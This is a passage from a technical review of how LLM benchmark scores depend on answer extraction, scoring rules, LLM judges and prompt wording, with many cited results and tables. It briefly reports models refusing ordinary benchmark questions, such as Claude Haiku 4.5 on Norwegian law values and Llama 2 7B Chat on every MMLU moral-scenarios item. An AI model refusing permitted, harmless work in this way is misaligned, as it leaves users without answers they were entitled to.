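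| counted as wrong | 810 / 1,000 = 81.0% | 85.0% | B, by 4.0 points |
| replaced by a random guess from four options | (810 + 25) / 1,000 = 83.5% | 85.0% | B, by 1.5 points |

The relevant score for model A is 81 per cent if the user needs a label for every item and won't repair the output. To find out which model is better at recognising topics, someone would have to read the 100 answers the program could not parse. If more than 40 of them name the right label, model A is better.

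Leaving these answers out also makes the test easier if they come mostly from hard questions. The failure rates in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) suggest that they often do. For Ministral-3 8B, pattern matching failed on none of the answers to ARC-Challenge, 1.4 per cent of those to MMLU and 25 per cent of those to GPQA, which is much harder.

Recent benchmarks follow different rules. *LDU-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models recognise defects in chip manufacturing, counts invalid JSON and labels outside the permitted list as wrong, because a model that ignores the format would be of little use in practice. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves out invalid answers. They made up only 1.51 per cent of all outputs, so the average score could hardly change. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) counts them as wrong but also reports the share of readable answers, which was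 57.7 per cent in one of its 21 runs and at least 94.8 per cent in the others. With both numbers, a reader can work out the score under either rule:

accuracy on all items = share of readable answers × accuracy on readable answers

Leaving out unreadable answers doesn't always change the conclusions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) had models sort scanned documents into 16 categories with three different prompts. Mistral 7B gave unreadable answers for 2,771 of the 38,377 documents, and gpt-oss-20b for 9. Leaving out such documents raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points with every prompt, but the prompts still ranked in the same order by accuracy.

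In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), by contrast, a poor extraction rule would have reversed the main result. The original extraction program failed on 19.5 per cent of zero-shot answers and on 76 per cent of answers when the prompt included five solved examples, because the examples changed how the models wrote. Llama 3.3 70B ranked last with that program, but was the strongest zero-shot model after the testers switched to better patterns. The new patterns also cut the failure rate at high shot counts to about 2 per cent, so the original program had caused nearly all of those failures.

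Newer and larger models can also produce many unreadable answers. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation influence a model's judgments, 22.3 per cent of answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and 28.4 per cent from Qwen3 30B were unreadable, compared with 0.05 per cent from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The same count can hide quite different behaviour. *norregel* (2026) asks models for numerical values in Norwegian law. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 827 answers that the scoring program couldn't interpret, and all 30 in a random sample were refusals. For NB-Llama 8B, 9 of 30 sampled answers contained a single value in an unexpected format. A more tolerant program could read 113 of that model's 604 uninterpretable answers. Better extraction can recover a misread value, but a refusal contains nothing to recover. (An AI tool, Claude Code, sorted these samples, so the categories may contain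 some errors.)

A model can also refuse a question because of its topic rather than because it cannot answer. When Wang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat zero-shot, it refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. It failed the subject when they read its written answers but scored much higher when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters.

### First-token probabilities and written answers

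That comparison of letter probabilities uses only the first token of the answer. It suits a base model whose prompt ends with "Answer:", but an instruction-tuned model may begin with "Sure" or with a refusal. All four letters are then unlikely first tokens, and the most probable of them may not be the option the model gives in its full answer.

Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran six instruction-tuned models zero-shot on MMLU, asked for a single letter, and used a trained classifier to read the written answers.

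| Model | Different choice, % of items | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

The two methods' scores differ far less than the answers they extract. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the methods disagreed on 15.1 per cent of the questions, but accuracy changed by only 0.8 points. Among these disagreements, the written answer was right about as often as the first token, and sometimes both were wrong. Two methods can therefore produce similar scores even when they extract different answers. The ranking of the six models also stayed the same, although Mistral 7B v0.1's lead over Llama 2 13B grew from 4.4 points with written answers to 11.0 with first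 tokens.

The disagreement was larger on opinion-poll questions, where refusals are common, and reached 66.2 per cent for Llama 2 7B. Adding a sample of the answer format sometimes increased it. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B gave C the highest first-token probability about 85 per cent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

Later work in 2024 and 2025 mostly confirmed the problem. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when the testers altered the questions. The two methods were about equally stable for Mistral, whose first tokens matched its written answers. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) points out that even a valid first letter can mislead, as in "A possible answer could be C", where the first "A" is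 only an article. Its remedy is prefilling, in which the tester writes the opening words of the model's answer so that a letter naturally comes next.

Cook and Song's results suggest that the gap in accuracy may be small in newer models. For many closed models, testers can't make the comparison. *MORABLES* (2025), a test about the morals of fables, reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did not return token probabilities. GPT-4o returned a limited list of them, which consistently included the answer letters.

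### One set of outputs, two scorers

Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LAZYREVIEW*, used two scorers on a classification task with long label names. They collected passages from peer reviews of language-processing papers and sorted them by type of careless criticism, such as "The results are not novel". They then had seven open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters choose the type. One scorer used string matching to look for the correct label in the answer. The other was GPT-3.5, which decided whether the answer meant the same as the correct label. These are zero-shot accuracies for five of the models, in per cent:

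| Model | String matching | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5 6B | 35.3 | 56.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.8 | 47.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.7 | 44.4 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 22.2 | 52.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.2 | 15.6 |

Mistral leads Gemma by 5.6 points when string matching is used to score the answers, but trails it by 4.4 points when GPT-3.5 scores them. The test had only 50 passages, so neither lead is good evidence that one model is better. But both methods scored the same outputs, so the reversal comes entirely from the scoring.

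Purkayastha and colleagues regard the string-matching score as a lower bound and the GPT-3.5 score as an upper bound. String matching did not match "The writing needs to be clear" to the class for language errors and writing style. GPT-3.5 confused similar classes, such as "not surprising" and "not novel". A manual check of 50 answers per model showed that GPT-3.5 was clearly too lenient, rejecting only 36 per cent of Mistral's wrong answers.

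The evidence for the lower bound is weaker. In the same check, string matching had a recall of 1.00 on correct answers for five of the seven models, which would mean it missed none of them. It also accepted some wrong answers, so its score could be too high as well.

The two scoring methods sometimes gave different scores even when there were only two classes. When the models had to say whether a passage was "lazy thinking" or "not lazy thinking", Llama 2 13B scored 60.2 with string matching and 73.1 with GPT-3.5. These labels are also hard to tell apart with a simple search, because "not lazy thinking" contains "lazy thinking".

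### Checking LLM judges against people

Testers check whether a judge is reliable by having people mark a sample of the same answers. Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) did this in *KMMMU* for a zero-shot benchmark of 3,466 Korean exam questions with images. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer, and returns only "TRUE" or "FALSE". Three people marked 600 outputs, 100 from each of six models.

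The judge agreed with the human markers on an average of 92.1 per cent of outputs when given only the final answer extracted by a program, compared with 74.2 per cent when given the whole response. The human markers agreed with one another on about 95 per cent, so some of the remaining disagreement concerns answers that are hard for anyone to mark.

Most of the difference came from two reasoning models. For Qwen3-32B-Thinking, the judge agreed with the human markers 92.5 per cent of the time when it was given the extracted answer and 49.5 per cent when it was given the full response. Many of the model's full responses had no complete final answer, and on these agreement was 20 per cent. The judge probably treated promising reasoning as a correct answer.

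Extracting the answer before judging it brings back some of the older errors. Some models wrote out the text of the correct option instead of its number, and the judge could then mark them wrong.

An agreement rate also doesn't show how far a judge shifts the score. If *a* is the model's true accuracy, *s* the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then:

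measured accuracy = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Suppose the true accuracy is 40 per cent. If a judge errs on 5 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones, the measured accuracy is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 41 per cent. If another judge accepts every right answer and 8.3 per cent of wrong ones, the measured accuracy is 45 per cent, although both judges agree with people on 95 per cent of answers. A useful check therefore gives the share of right answers accepted (*s*) and the share of wrong answers accepted (*f*) separately for each model, since a judge that accepts more wrong answers in one model's style can change the ranking. In Lee and colleagues' check, agreement on extracted answers ranged from 88 to 98 per cent between models.

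*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) checked both pattern matching and an LLM judge against human marking. A person marked three models' answers to 100 questions from each of four tests, 1,200 answers in all, and the paper measured how closely each method correlated with those marks. A correlation, like an agreement rate, doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient.

A judge's verdict is also a written answer that a program has to read. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), seven models gave 52,500 verdicts, of which 94.2 per cent were readable. The smallest model's verdicts were unreadable in 23 per cent of cases. A judge's estimated error rate changed by up to 6.1 percentage points depending on whether unreadable verdicts were counted as positive, counted as negative or left out, though the change was less than 2 points for five of the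 seven models.

### Output limits and required formats

Models that reason at length may never reach the label. Lee and colleagues told every model to reason before putting its final answer in a marked box on the last line, and they counted an empty box as wrong. In the sample that people checked, 31 per cent of the responses from Qwen3-32B-Thinking and 22 per cent of those from Qwen3-30B-Thinking had no complete final answer, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-5 mini. Long reasoning isn't the only cause, because the figure was 51 per cent for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without extended reasoning.

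They also examined 25 mathematics and statistics questions that the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-32B answered correctly and the thinking version did not. In 18 of them, the thinking version's reasoning was not noticeably worse, but the model stopped without a fully resolved answer. Such failures matter to a user, but they don't show that the model can't do the mathematics.

A low token limit can produce the same result in a model that would otherwise have finished its answer. If a model completes 70 per cent of its answers within the limit and gets 80 per cent of those right, its score is 0.70 × 0.80 = 56 per cent. Purkayastha and colleagues allowed 30 tokens, and Molfese and colleagues allowed 512. Either limit may be enough for a model that answers immediately, but neither is enough for one that first generates thousands of tokens of reasoning.

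Very few answers can be lost when the model has enough room to respond and a clear format to follow. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) reports that its program could interpret 789 of 792 answers in the main experiment, and that only two had stopped at the length limit. All 792 were counted when calculating accuracy.

Molfese and colleagues found that strict answer formats make the label easier to extract but can impair the model's reasoning. For example, a model that has to begin its answer with a letter can't work through the problem first.

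The tester can avoid this by letting the model reason freely and imposing the format only at the end. When pattern matching found no valid choice, *KV Cache Steering* removed the end of the answer, added "So the correct choice is" again and allowed only the permitted letters as the next token. This always yields a letter, even if the model had not settled on an option, so some unreadable answers become guesses that are scored like real choices.

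## Is the sensitivity in the model, the prompt or the scoring?

Prompt sensitivity is how much a score changes between prompts that ask for the same thing. It can come from the model, the prompt or the scoring rule, though many researchers treat it as a weakness of language models. Suppose a model's answer to an AG News item counts as right with one template and wrong with another. The model may have classified the item differently. The second prompt may have left out the list of permitted labels. Or the model may have given the right answer both times, and the scoring rule missed it the second time. To tell these cases apart, researchers change the model, the prompt or the scoring rule and keep the other two fixed.

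### The same prompts with a different scoring rule

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, kept the prompts and changed the scoring. They tested seven instruction-tuned models, four of them open with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). For each of six benchmarks they used twelve prompt templates, most of them paraphrases by GPT-4o. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, all zero-shot, they scored the open models both by comparing the log-probabilities of the options and by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the models' written answers matched the correct ones.

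With log-probabilities, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25, the level of guessing, to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates. With written answers and the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of the models also became more stable. The next table gives Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over all pairs of templates:

| Test | Log-probabilities, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
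|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The first two columns of figures cover the same four open models, while the last adds the three commercial models, which makes high correlations easier to reach. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, but in a ranking of seven it lowers it only to 0.96. On GPQA-Diamond, the correlation for the four open models is just 0.50, lower than the 0.6 that two separate swaps of neighbours would give. Models of this size probably score close together on such a hard test, so small changes in accuracy can reorder them.

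The templates may explain why log-probabilities did so badly. All twelve list the options, but five ask for the answer in a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction begins with "I", so the letter probabilities reveal little about its choice. Four others number the options instead of lettering them.

Comparing probabilities can be reliable. Seleznyov and colleagues used prompts with two solved examples and found that Gemma 2 9B's scores varied far less when based on label probabilities than when based on exact matching of its written answers. The examples presumably made a label the natural next token.

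Hua and colleagues let the models write their answers freely only when the judge marked them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a good extraction program would have worked as well as the judge. Their results on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, suggest that it might. The models wrote out their MATH answers under both scoring methods, and the rank correlation was 0.96 whether the judge or a program that recognises equivalent formulas marked them. But the MATH prompts were few-shot, and differed only in their solved examples and in small details of wording, such as "Problem" instead of "Task". The examples showed the models how to write an answer, so this was probably an easier case for a program.

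The same change in scoring also made older models' scores more consistent. For Llama 2 7B Chat, it cut the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018 and raised mean accuracy from 0.37 to 0.56. Hua and colleagues conclude that most of the prompt sensitivity had always come from the scoring, so newer models did not fix it.

### Stable scores can hide changing answers

Hua and colleagues also had three students mark by hand the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. For Gemma 2, the right-or-wrong verdict was the same under every template for 86 per cent of the ARC-Challenge questions, 80 per cent of the OpenBookQA questions and 52 per cent of the GPQA-Diamond questions. Random sampling of tokens can't explain the changes on the other questions, because the model always wrote its most likely token. Some of the changes may be due to unclear answers, which the students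 had to mark as wrong.

Accuracy can stay nearly constant despite such changes because gains and losses cancel out. On ARC-Challenge, 14 per cent of the questions changed. If each of these had an even chance of being right under any template, independently of the others, the standard deviation of accuracy on the full test of 1,172 questions would be

√(0.14 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,172) ≈ 0.0055

This is close to the 0.005 that Hua and colleagues measured. The stable score is therefore consistent with a model changing its answer to about one question in seven. The match is rough because the 14 per cent comes from only 50 questions. Such changes hardly matter for ranking models, but they matter to someone who needs the right label for a particular text.

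The judge can also add variation. The accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.005 when GPT-4o mini was the judge and 0.020 when Gemini judged its own answers. For the other six models, the choice of judge made little difference.

The wording of a judge's prompt can also matter. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares two judge prompts with the same meaning on ten questions. GPT-4o mini preferred the same response under both prompts on eight of them, and GPT-4.1 mini on seven. Ten questions are very few, and choosing the better of two responses leaves more room for doubt than checking an answer against a known solution. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sorts 50 judge prompts by six features of wording, such as how they describe the judge's role, and finds no feature that consistently raises agreement between judge models.

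### The same scoring rule with clearer prompts

Pecher and colleagues suspected that the sensitivity came from the prompts. They call a prompt underspecified if it gives no instruction or does not define the labels. For each of seven datasets, they compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted answers. Three datasets were classification tasks: AG News, SST2 (positive and negative film reviews) and ISEAR (seven emotions). The other four were MMLU, the easy and hard parts of ARC, and CommonsenseQA. They tested five open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The main comparison was zero-shot.

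On the multiple-choice tests, the spread in accuracy averaged 20 to 30 per cent with minimal prompts and 2 to 3 per cent with instructions. The paper doesn't define the spread, which may be a standard deviation. Average accuracy rose by only about 3 per cent, so the instructions mainly removed the very bad results.

Results on the classification tasks were less consistent. On AG News, all the models did better with minimal prompts when the testers compared label probabilities. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B also did worse with instructions on SST2 and ISEAR, and in several cases their scores varied more. Most of these exceptions came from base models, but the AG News result also held for the instruction-tuned models. Pecher and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen AG News during training, but they did not test this.

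Instructions helped more clearly when the testers read the written answers. With minimal prompts, accuracy was often below chance because the models continued the text instead of answering. No judge could recover a label from such output, so better scoring can't replace a clear prompt here.

The fall in spread from 20–30 to 2–3 per cent may overstate the effect of the instructions, because the prompts with instructions are also more alike. All ten multiple-choice prompts with instructions ask for a single letter and end with "Answer:". Of the minimal prompts, two end that way, five end with a phrase such as "I think it is", and three stop right after the question. The text just before the answer strongly affects which token comes next, so similar endings alone would reduce the spread.

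The twelve multiple-choice templates of Hua and colleagues support this reading. They all contain an instruction and a list of options, yet Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 when the testers compared probabilities. For this scoring rule, the prompt evidently has to state the task clearly and also lead the model to put its label in the exact position being scored.

### Label probabilities as a warning sign

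Pecher and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave the labels. With minimal prompts, it was typically between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. At the lower end, the model is choosing between labels it would practically never write. Instruction prompts usually made the labels much more probable, but in many of the cases where these prompts lowered accuracy, they did not.

Prompts that gave the labels a higher average probability tended to score better. The correlation with accuracy was 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.53 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.34 for Llama 2 13B. A tester can calculate this average without knowing any correct answers, so it is an easy way to spot a bad prompt, though it works less well for some models.

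Pecher and colleagues describe choices between labels with such tiny probabilities as more or less random. Their results don't fully support this, since Llama 3.2 3B did well on SST2 despite very low label probabilities. If a review makes "positive" a thousand times as likely as "negative", the comparison is informative even when both probabilities are minute. But a slight change in the prompt can also shift these probabilities by large factors for reasons unrelated to the review.

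They then compared several remedies:

| Remedy | Effect | Still zero-shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Two solved examples per class | largest and most consistent gain in accuracy and stability | no |
| Calibration with an empty input | slightly smaller and less consistent gain | yes |
| Instruction-tuned instead of base model | accuracy up by about 1–15% with minimal prompts and 6–21% with instructions | yes |
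| Many placeholder tokens added to the prompt | often a large loss, sometimes to below guessing | yes |

For Llama 3.1 8B, calibration did 1.5 points better than solved examples on SST2 but 8 points worse on AG News. Using both brought little further improvement, which suggests that they correct the same problem. But solved examples turn the test into a few-shot one, so they can't be used to improve a zero-shot score. A tester who needs a zero-shot score can combine an instruction-tuned model with a full instruction, and calibrate if the scoring uses probabilities.

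### Category names and what annotators put in them

A prompt that lists every label can still leave part of the task unspecified, because the names don't show where the annotators drew the boundaries. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* measures this with three zero-shot prompts for sorting scanned documents. One gives only the category names. Another adds definitions based on the dataset, explaining, for example, that "budget" includes cheque stubs and requests for campaign contributions. The third instead has ordinary dictionary definitions, written without reference to the dataset. All three use the same instruction and output format, and the models read text that software had extracted from the scans.

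The auditors ran the prompts on 38,377 test documents and on 1,001 newer documents from other sources, called RVL-CDIP-N, that belong to the same categories. Accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

| Documents | Model | Names only | Dataset definitions | Dictionary definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVL-CDIP | Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6 | 73.8 | 67.8 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 64.6 | 70.6 | 64.8 |
| | Qwen3 32B | 62.3 | 63.6 | 58.6 |
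| | Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| RVL-CDIP-N | Llama 4 Maverick | 87.8 | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 84.3 | 83.2 | 82.3 |
| | Qwen3 32B | 85.4 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| | Mistral 7B | 78.2 | 76.4 | 68.3 |

The dataset definitions raised the accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b by about 6 points on RVL-CDIP. Dictionary definitions of similar length left both scores almost unchanged, so prompt length alone can't explain the gain. The advantage also disappeared on the newer documents, where the annotators' conventions for RVL-CDIP don't apply. For these two models, the prompts therefore differ mostly in what they reveal about the benchmark. Because the prompts aren't equivalent, counting those 6 points as a failure to treat equivalent prompts alike would be misleading.

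Other differences in the table are harder to explain. Dictionary definitions lowered Mistral's accuracy by almost 10 points on the newer documents and Qwen's by 3.6. Perhaps the definitions were too narrow for some of the documents, or the models handled the extra text badly.

Definitions also affected how often the models rejected documents that fit none of the categories. The auditors added a "none of the above" option to each prompt and tested the prompts on 2,909 such documents. When the prompt gave only the category names, gpt-oss-20b rejected 37 per cent of them, compared with 52 per cent with the dataset definitions and 59 per cent with the dictionary definitions. The auditors didn't measure how often the model wrongly rejected documents that did fit, so the higher rates may not mean more accurate classification.

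A definition may improve a model's answers even if the model doesn't apply it as a rule. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this on three sets of political texts: news of US protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan and sentences from party manifestos. Adding the researchers' definitions to a list of labels raised Llama 3.3 70B's weighted F1 score (the average over classes, weighted by size) from 0.59 to 0.70 on the violence reports, but lowered it slightly on the protest news, from 0.66 to 0.65.

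They then attached each definition to a different label, so that the definition of a rally might stand next to the word "march". If a model followed the definitions, its answers would change accordingly. These are the results for Mistral 7B, without solved examples, in per cent of texts:

| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Other or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 categories) | 10.8 | 55.8 | 33.5 |
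| Violence in Pakistan (12) | 12.9 | 20.9 | 66.2 |
| Party manifestos (49) | 3.2 | 30.3 | 66.5 |

Mistral 7B relied much more on the usual meanings of the label names than on the definitions in the prompt. The test was unnatural, since a human reader might also take the mismatched definitions for a mistake, and the model is old. But the result helps explain why renaming a class can change a score even when the prompt defines the class carefully.

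Mishra and colleagues also found that randomly chosen solved examples lowered the score in all twelve of their comparisons, whereas examples similar to the text usually raised it. On the two tasks with large gains, copying the most common label among the similar examples achieved 74 to 93 per cent of the improvement. A gain from solved examples therefore doesn't prove that the zero-shot prompt was unclear, because the examples may supply part of the answer.

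### What happens inside the model

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer passes on a hidden state, a long list of numbers for every token. If two prompts with the same meaning lead to different answers, researchers can look for the layer where the difference arises.

Pecher and colleagues trained a classifier, or probe, for each layer of the model to predict the correct label from that layer's output. On SST2 and AG News, probes from the middle layers onwards did well with both minimal and instruction prompts. On the multiple-choice tests, minimal prompts lowered the probes' accuracy by about 10 per cent on average and made it more variable. The researchers conclude that an underspecified prompt disturbs the model's internal processing as well as its output.

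The multiple-choice result is the more convincing of the two. A probe trained on thousands of labelled news stories can learn to recognise sports news from traces of the words alone, even if the model never computed the topic. The correct letter in an exam question has no such link to the wording, so a probe can hardly find it unless the model has at least partly computed the answer.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. They treat the part of the model after a given layer as a function that turns a hidden state *h* into the log-probability of the next token *t*. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line, gives

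log P(t | h₁) − log P(t | h₀) ≈ ∇log P(t | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient ∇log P describes how the log-probability responds to small changes in each number of the hidden state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so approximately

|log P(t | h₁) − log P(t | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log P(t | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If either factor on the right is close to zero, both prompts give the token almost the same probability. If the gradient has length 0.05 and the states are 40 apart, the log-probabilities can differ by up to 2, so one prompt could make the token about seven times as likely as the other does (e² ≈ 7.4).

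Liu and Chu measured both factors, the distance between hidden states and the gradient, in eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, none with more than 4 billion parameters. They used twelve templates and 500 items from each of several datasets. In Llama 3.2 3B on ARC-Challenge, the distance grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose. An image classifier trained for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because the models push prompts with the same meaning apart. Typing errors pushed prompts further apart than paraphrases did.

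This explains how sensitivity can arise, but the evidence that it explains most of the sensitivity is weaker. The actual difference can be small even when the upper limit is high, because the hidden states may differ in directions that don't affect the token. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, which limits the distance between them to 2, but a distance of 70 is possible only if they did not scale the language models' vectors in the same way. If hidden states get longer in later layers, the distance between them will grow even when they point in much the same direction.

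They also forced the hidden states of two prompts to be equal at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced the sensitivity. This confirms that the difference between the states matters, as expected, since the later layers compute the answer from those states.

Liu and Chu also found that, in nine of the eleven models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, than the question did. A large effect on the logit need not change the model's answer, because a template can raise the logits of all the answer letters together. If the logits of A and B rise from 5 and 4 to 8 and 7, the model still chooses A. Liu and Chu acknowledge that they followed only one token at a time.

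*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) supports the idea that hidden states can differ without losing their common meaning. It examines how the question "What emotion does this text express?" changes the hidden states of Llama 3 8B Instruct. A transformation fitted to this wording also worked for three paraphrases, mainly in the deeper layers. At least in this task, the model processed the different wordings similarly just before it answered.

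A model sometimes represents the correct answer internally but outputs a wrong one. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on counting repeated tokens, using five wordings of one instruction. The correct answer was 10. Under the original wording, the state entering a late layer represented 10, but the model wrote 14. Under another wording, the state represented 8, but the model wrote 10. Neither better scoring nor a clearer prompt would obviously fix this, so the sensitivity here is in the model, although the example covers only one task in one small model.

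Training and size seem to reduce such effects. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* covers 50 open models and measures how small prompt changes alter interactions, the joint effects of groups of input words on the output. Models were less sensitive with fine-tuning, greater size, solved examples in the prompt, and a dense architecture, in which every parameter is active for every token. All four factors mainly stabilized interactions between only a few words. This fits the large gains that Pecher and colleagues got from instruction-tuned models.

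### How much each explanation accounts for

The reductions from changing the scoring and changing the prompts can't be added together, because both changes largely fixed the same fault. When Hua and colleagues changed the scoring, Gemma 2's standard deviation on ARC-Challenge fell by 98 per cent. When Pecher and colleagues changed the prompts, the spread on multiple-choice tests fell by about 90 per cent. Comparing label probabilities works only if the prompt leads the model to give a label next. A tester can either change the prompt so that it does or use a scoring rule that doesn't require it. Neither team tested both minimal and full prompts under both probability scoring and judged answers, so nobody can yet say how much each change contributes on its own.

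For base models, the prompt is the main source of sensitivity, because a judge can't find a label in an output that doesn't contain one. The evidence comes from models of up to 13 billion parameters. Adding an instruction can also worsen their scores, as it did on AG News.

For small instruction-tuned models, scoring accounts for most of the variation in accuracy on multiple-choice tests if the prompt lists the options. The remaining variation is concentrated in hard questions. Gemma 2's answers to GPQA-Diamond changed between right and wrong far more often than its answers to ARC-Challenge, as one would expect if the model often gave several options similar probabilities. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) distinguishes two capabilities that an average score mixes: latent capability, which a model shows under at least one wording of a question, and reliable capability, which it shows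 under every wording.

In tests by Epoch AI and by Shimgekar and colleagues, wording alone had small effects on larger and more recent models when they could answer freely. Both used questions with a definite right answer. Prompts still matter a great deal when the categories are open to interpretation. Llama 4 Maverick gained 6 points when it was told the conventions of RVL-CDIP, and five models from 2026 put about 20 per cent of texts in a different category when Jo and colleagues changed the rating scale. Better scoring can't remove these differences, because the prompt partly defines the correct answer.

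## What do standard benchmark protocols fix, and what do they leave open?

A standard protocol fixes the prompt, the scoring rule and the other evaluation choices in advance and applies them to every model. Anyone who follows it should get nearly the same score for the same model, which removes much of the disagreement between published results. But results from one protocol can't show whether another reasonable protocol would have ranked the models in the same order.

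### HELM and the EleutherAI harness

Until 2022, many models had hardly any test results in common. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) introduced HELM in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. They compiled earlier results for 30 models on HELM's 16 core tasks and found that the average model had results for only 17.9 per cent of the tasks. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic had no test datasets in common. Liang and colleagues then ran the models themselves, which raised the average share to 96.0 per cent.

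Liang and colleagues gave all the models the same prompts, normally with five solved examples. They kept the prompts plain because they wanted developers to build models that respond well to ordinary language. They also published every prompt and output, so other researchers can check the scores or apply a different scoring rule.

Multiple-choice tests showed a limit of this approach. OPT-175B, a base model from Meta, scored 79.1 per cent on HellaSwag when each possible ending had its own zero-shot prompt, but 30.2 per cent, close to guessing, when a single 5-shot prompt listed all the endings. The first score made it one of the most accurate models on the test. The method that gave the highest accuracy also differed between models, so using one method for all would favour some of them. Liang and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem for fair standardisation and warn that a model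 with poor HELM scores may do well with other prompts.

The EleutherAI harness leaves more choices to its users. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe it as a tool for running any benchmark on any model. Users choose which benchmarks to run. Each benchmark comes with a default prompt and scoring rule, which users can change by editing a configuration file.

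To choose a default, the harness's maintainers use a procedure that most language model developers agree on, if there is one. Otherwise they use the benchmark's official implementation, and failing that, a procedure that most testers agree on. As a last resort, they pick one of the common versions themselves. Developers come first for practical reasons. They are harder to persuade than testers, and if they don't release a model, other researchers have to copy their methods. Developers also try new models first, and most users follow them anyway. The harness's defaults therefore tend to follow developers' habits instead of correcting them.

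Researchers can specify the prompt and the scoring rule by naming the harness task and the software version, and Biderman and colleagues report that this has become a de facto reporting standard. The version is essential because the maintainers sometimes change a task without renaming it, as they did with MMLU in 2023.

### Why developers kept their own setups

Developers have a commercial interest in high scores because they use them to attract customers and justify their investment in a model. Biderman and colleagues compare these scores to advertisements. Independent testers can't always check the results, because some models have never been public and others are expensive to test through paid services. Even Meta had to copy PaLM's scores from Google's report when it introduced the first LLaMA models.

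Many benchmarks also lack an official procedure that suits language models. Researchers created ARC and HellaSwag for systems that learned from a training set, so later teams had to write their own prompts. Biderman and colleagues examined some well-known benchmarks and found that current practice matched the original paper only for MMLU and MATH.

There is a technical reason as well, since the prompt style that suits one model can ruin the score of another. Biderman and colleagues tested five base models zero-shot in two styles on each of two benchmarks (accuracy in per cent):

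| Model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, letters | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 24.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 25.4 |
| Llama2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 |

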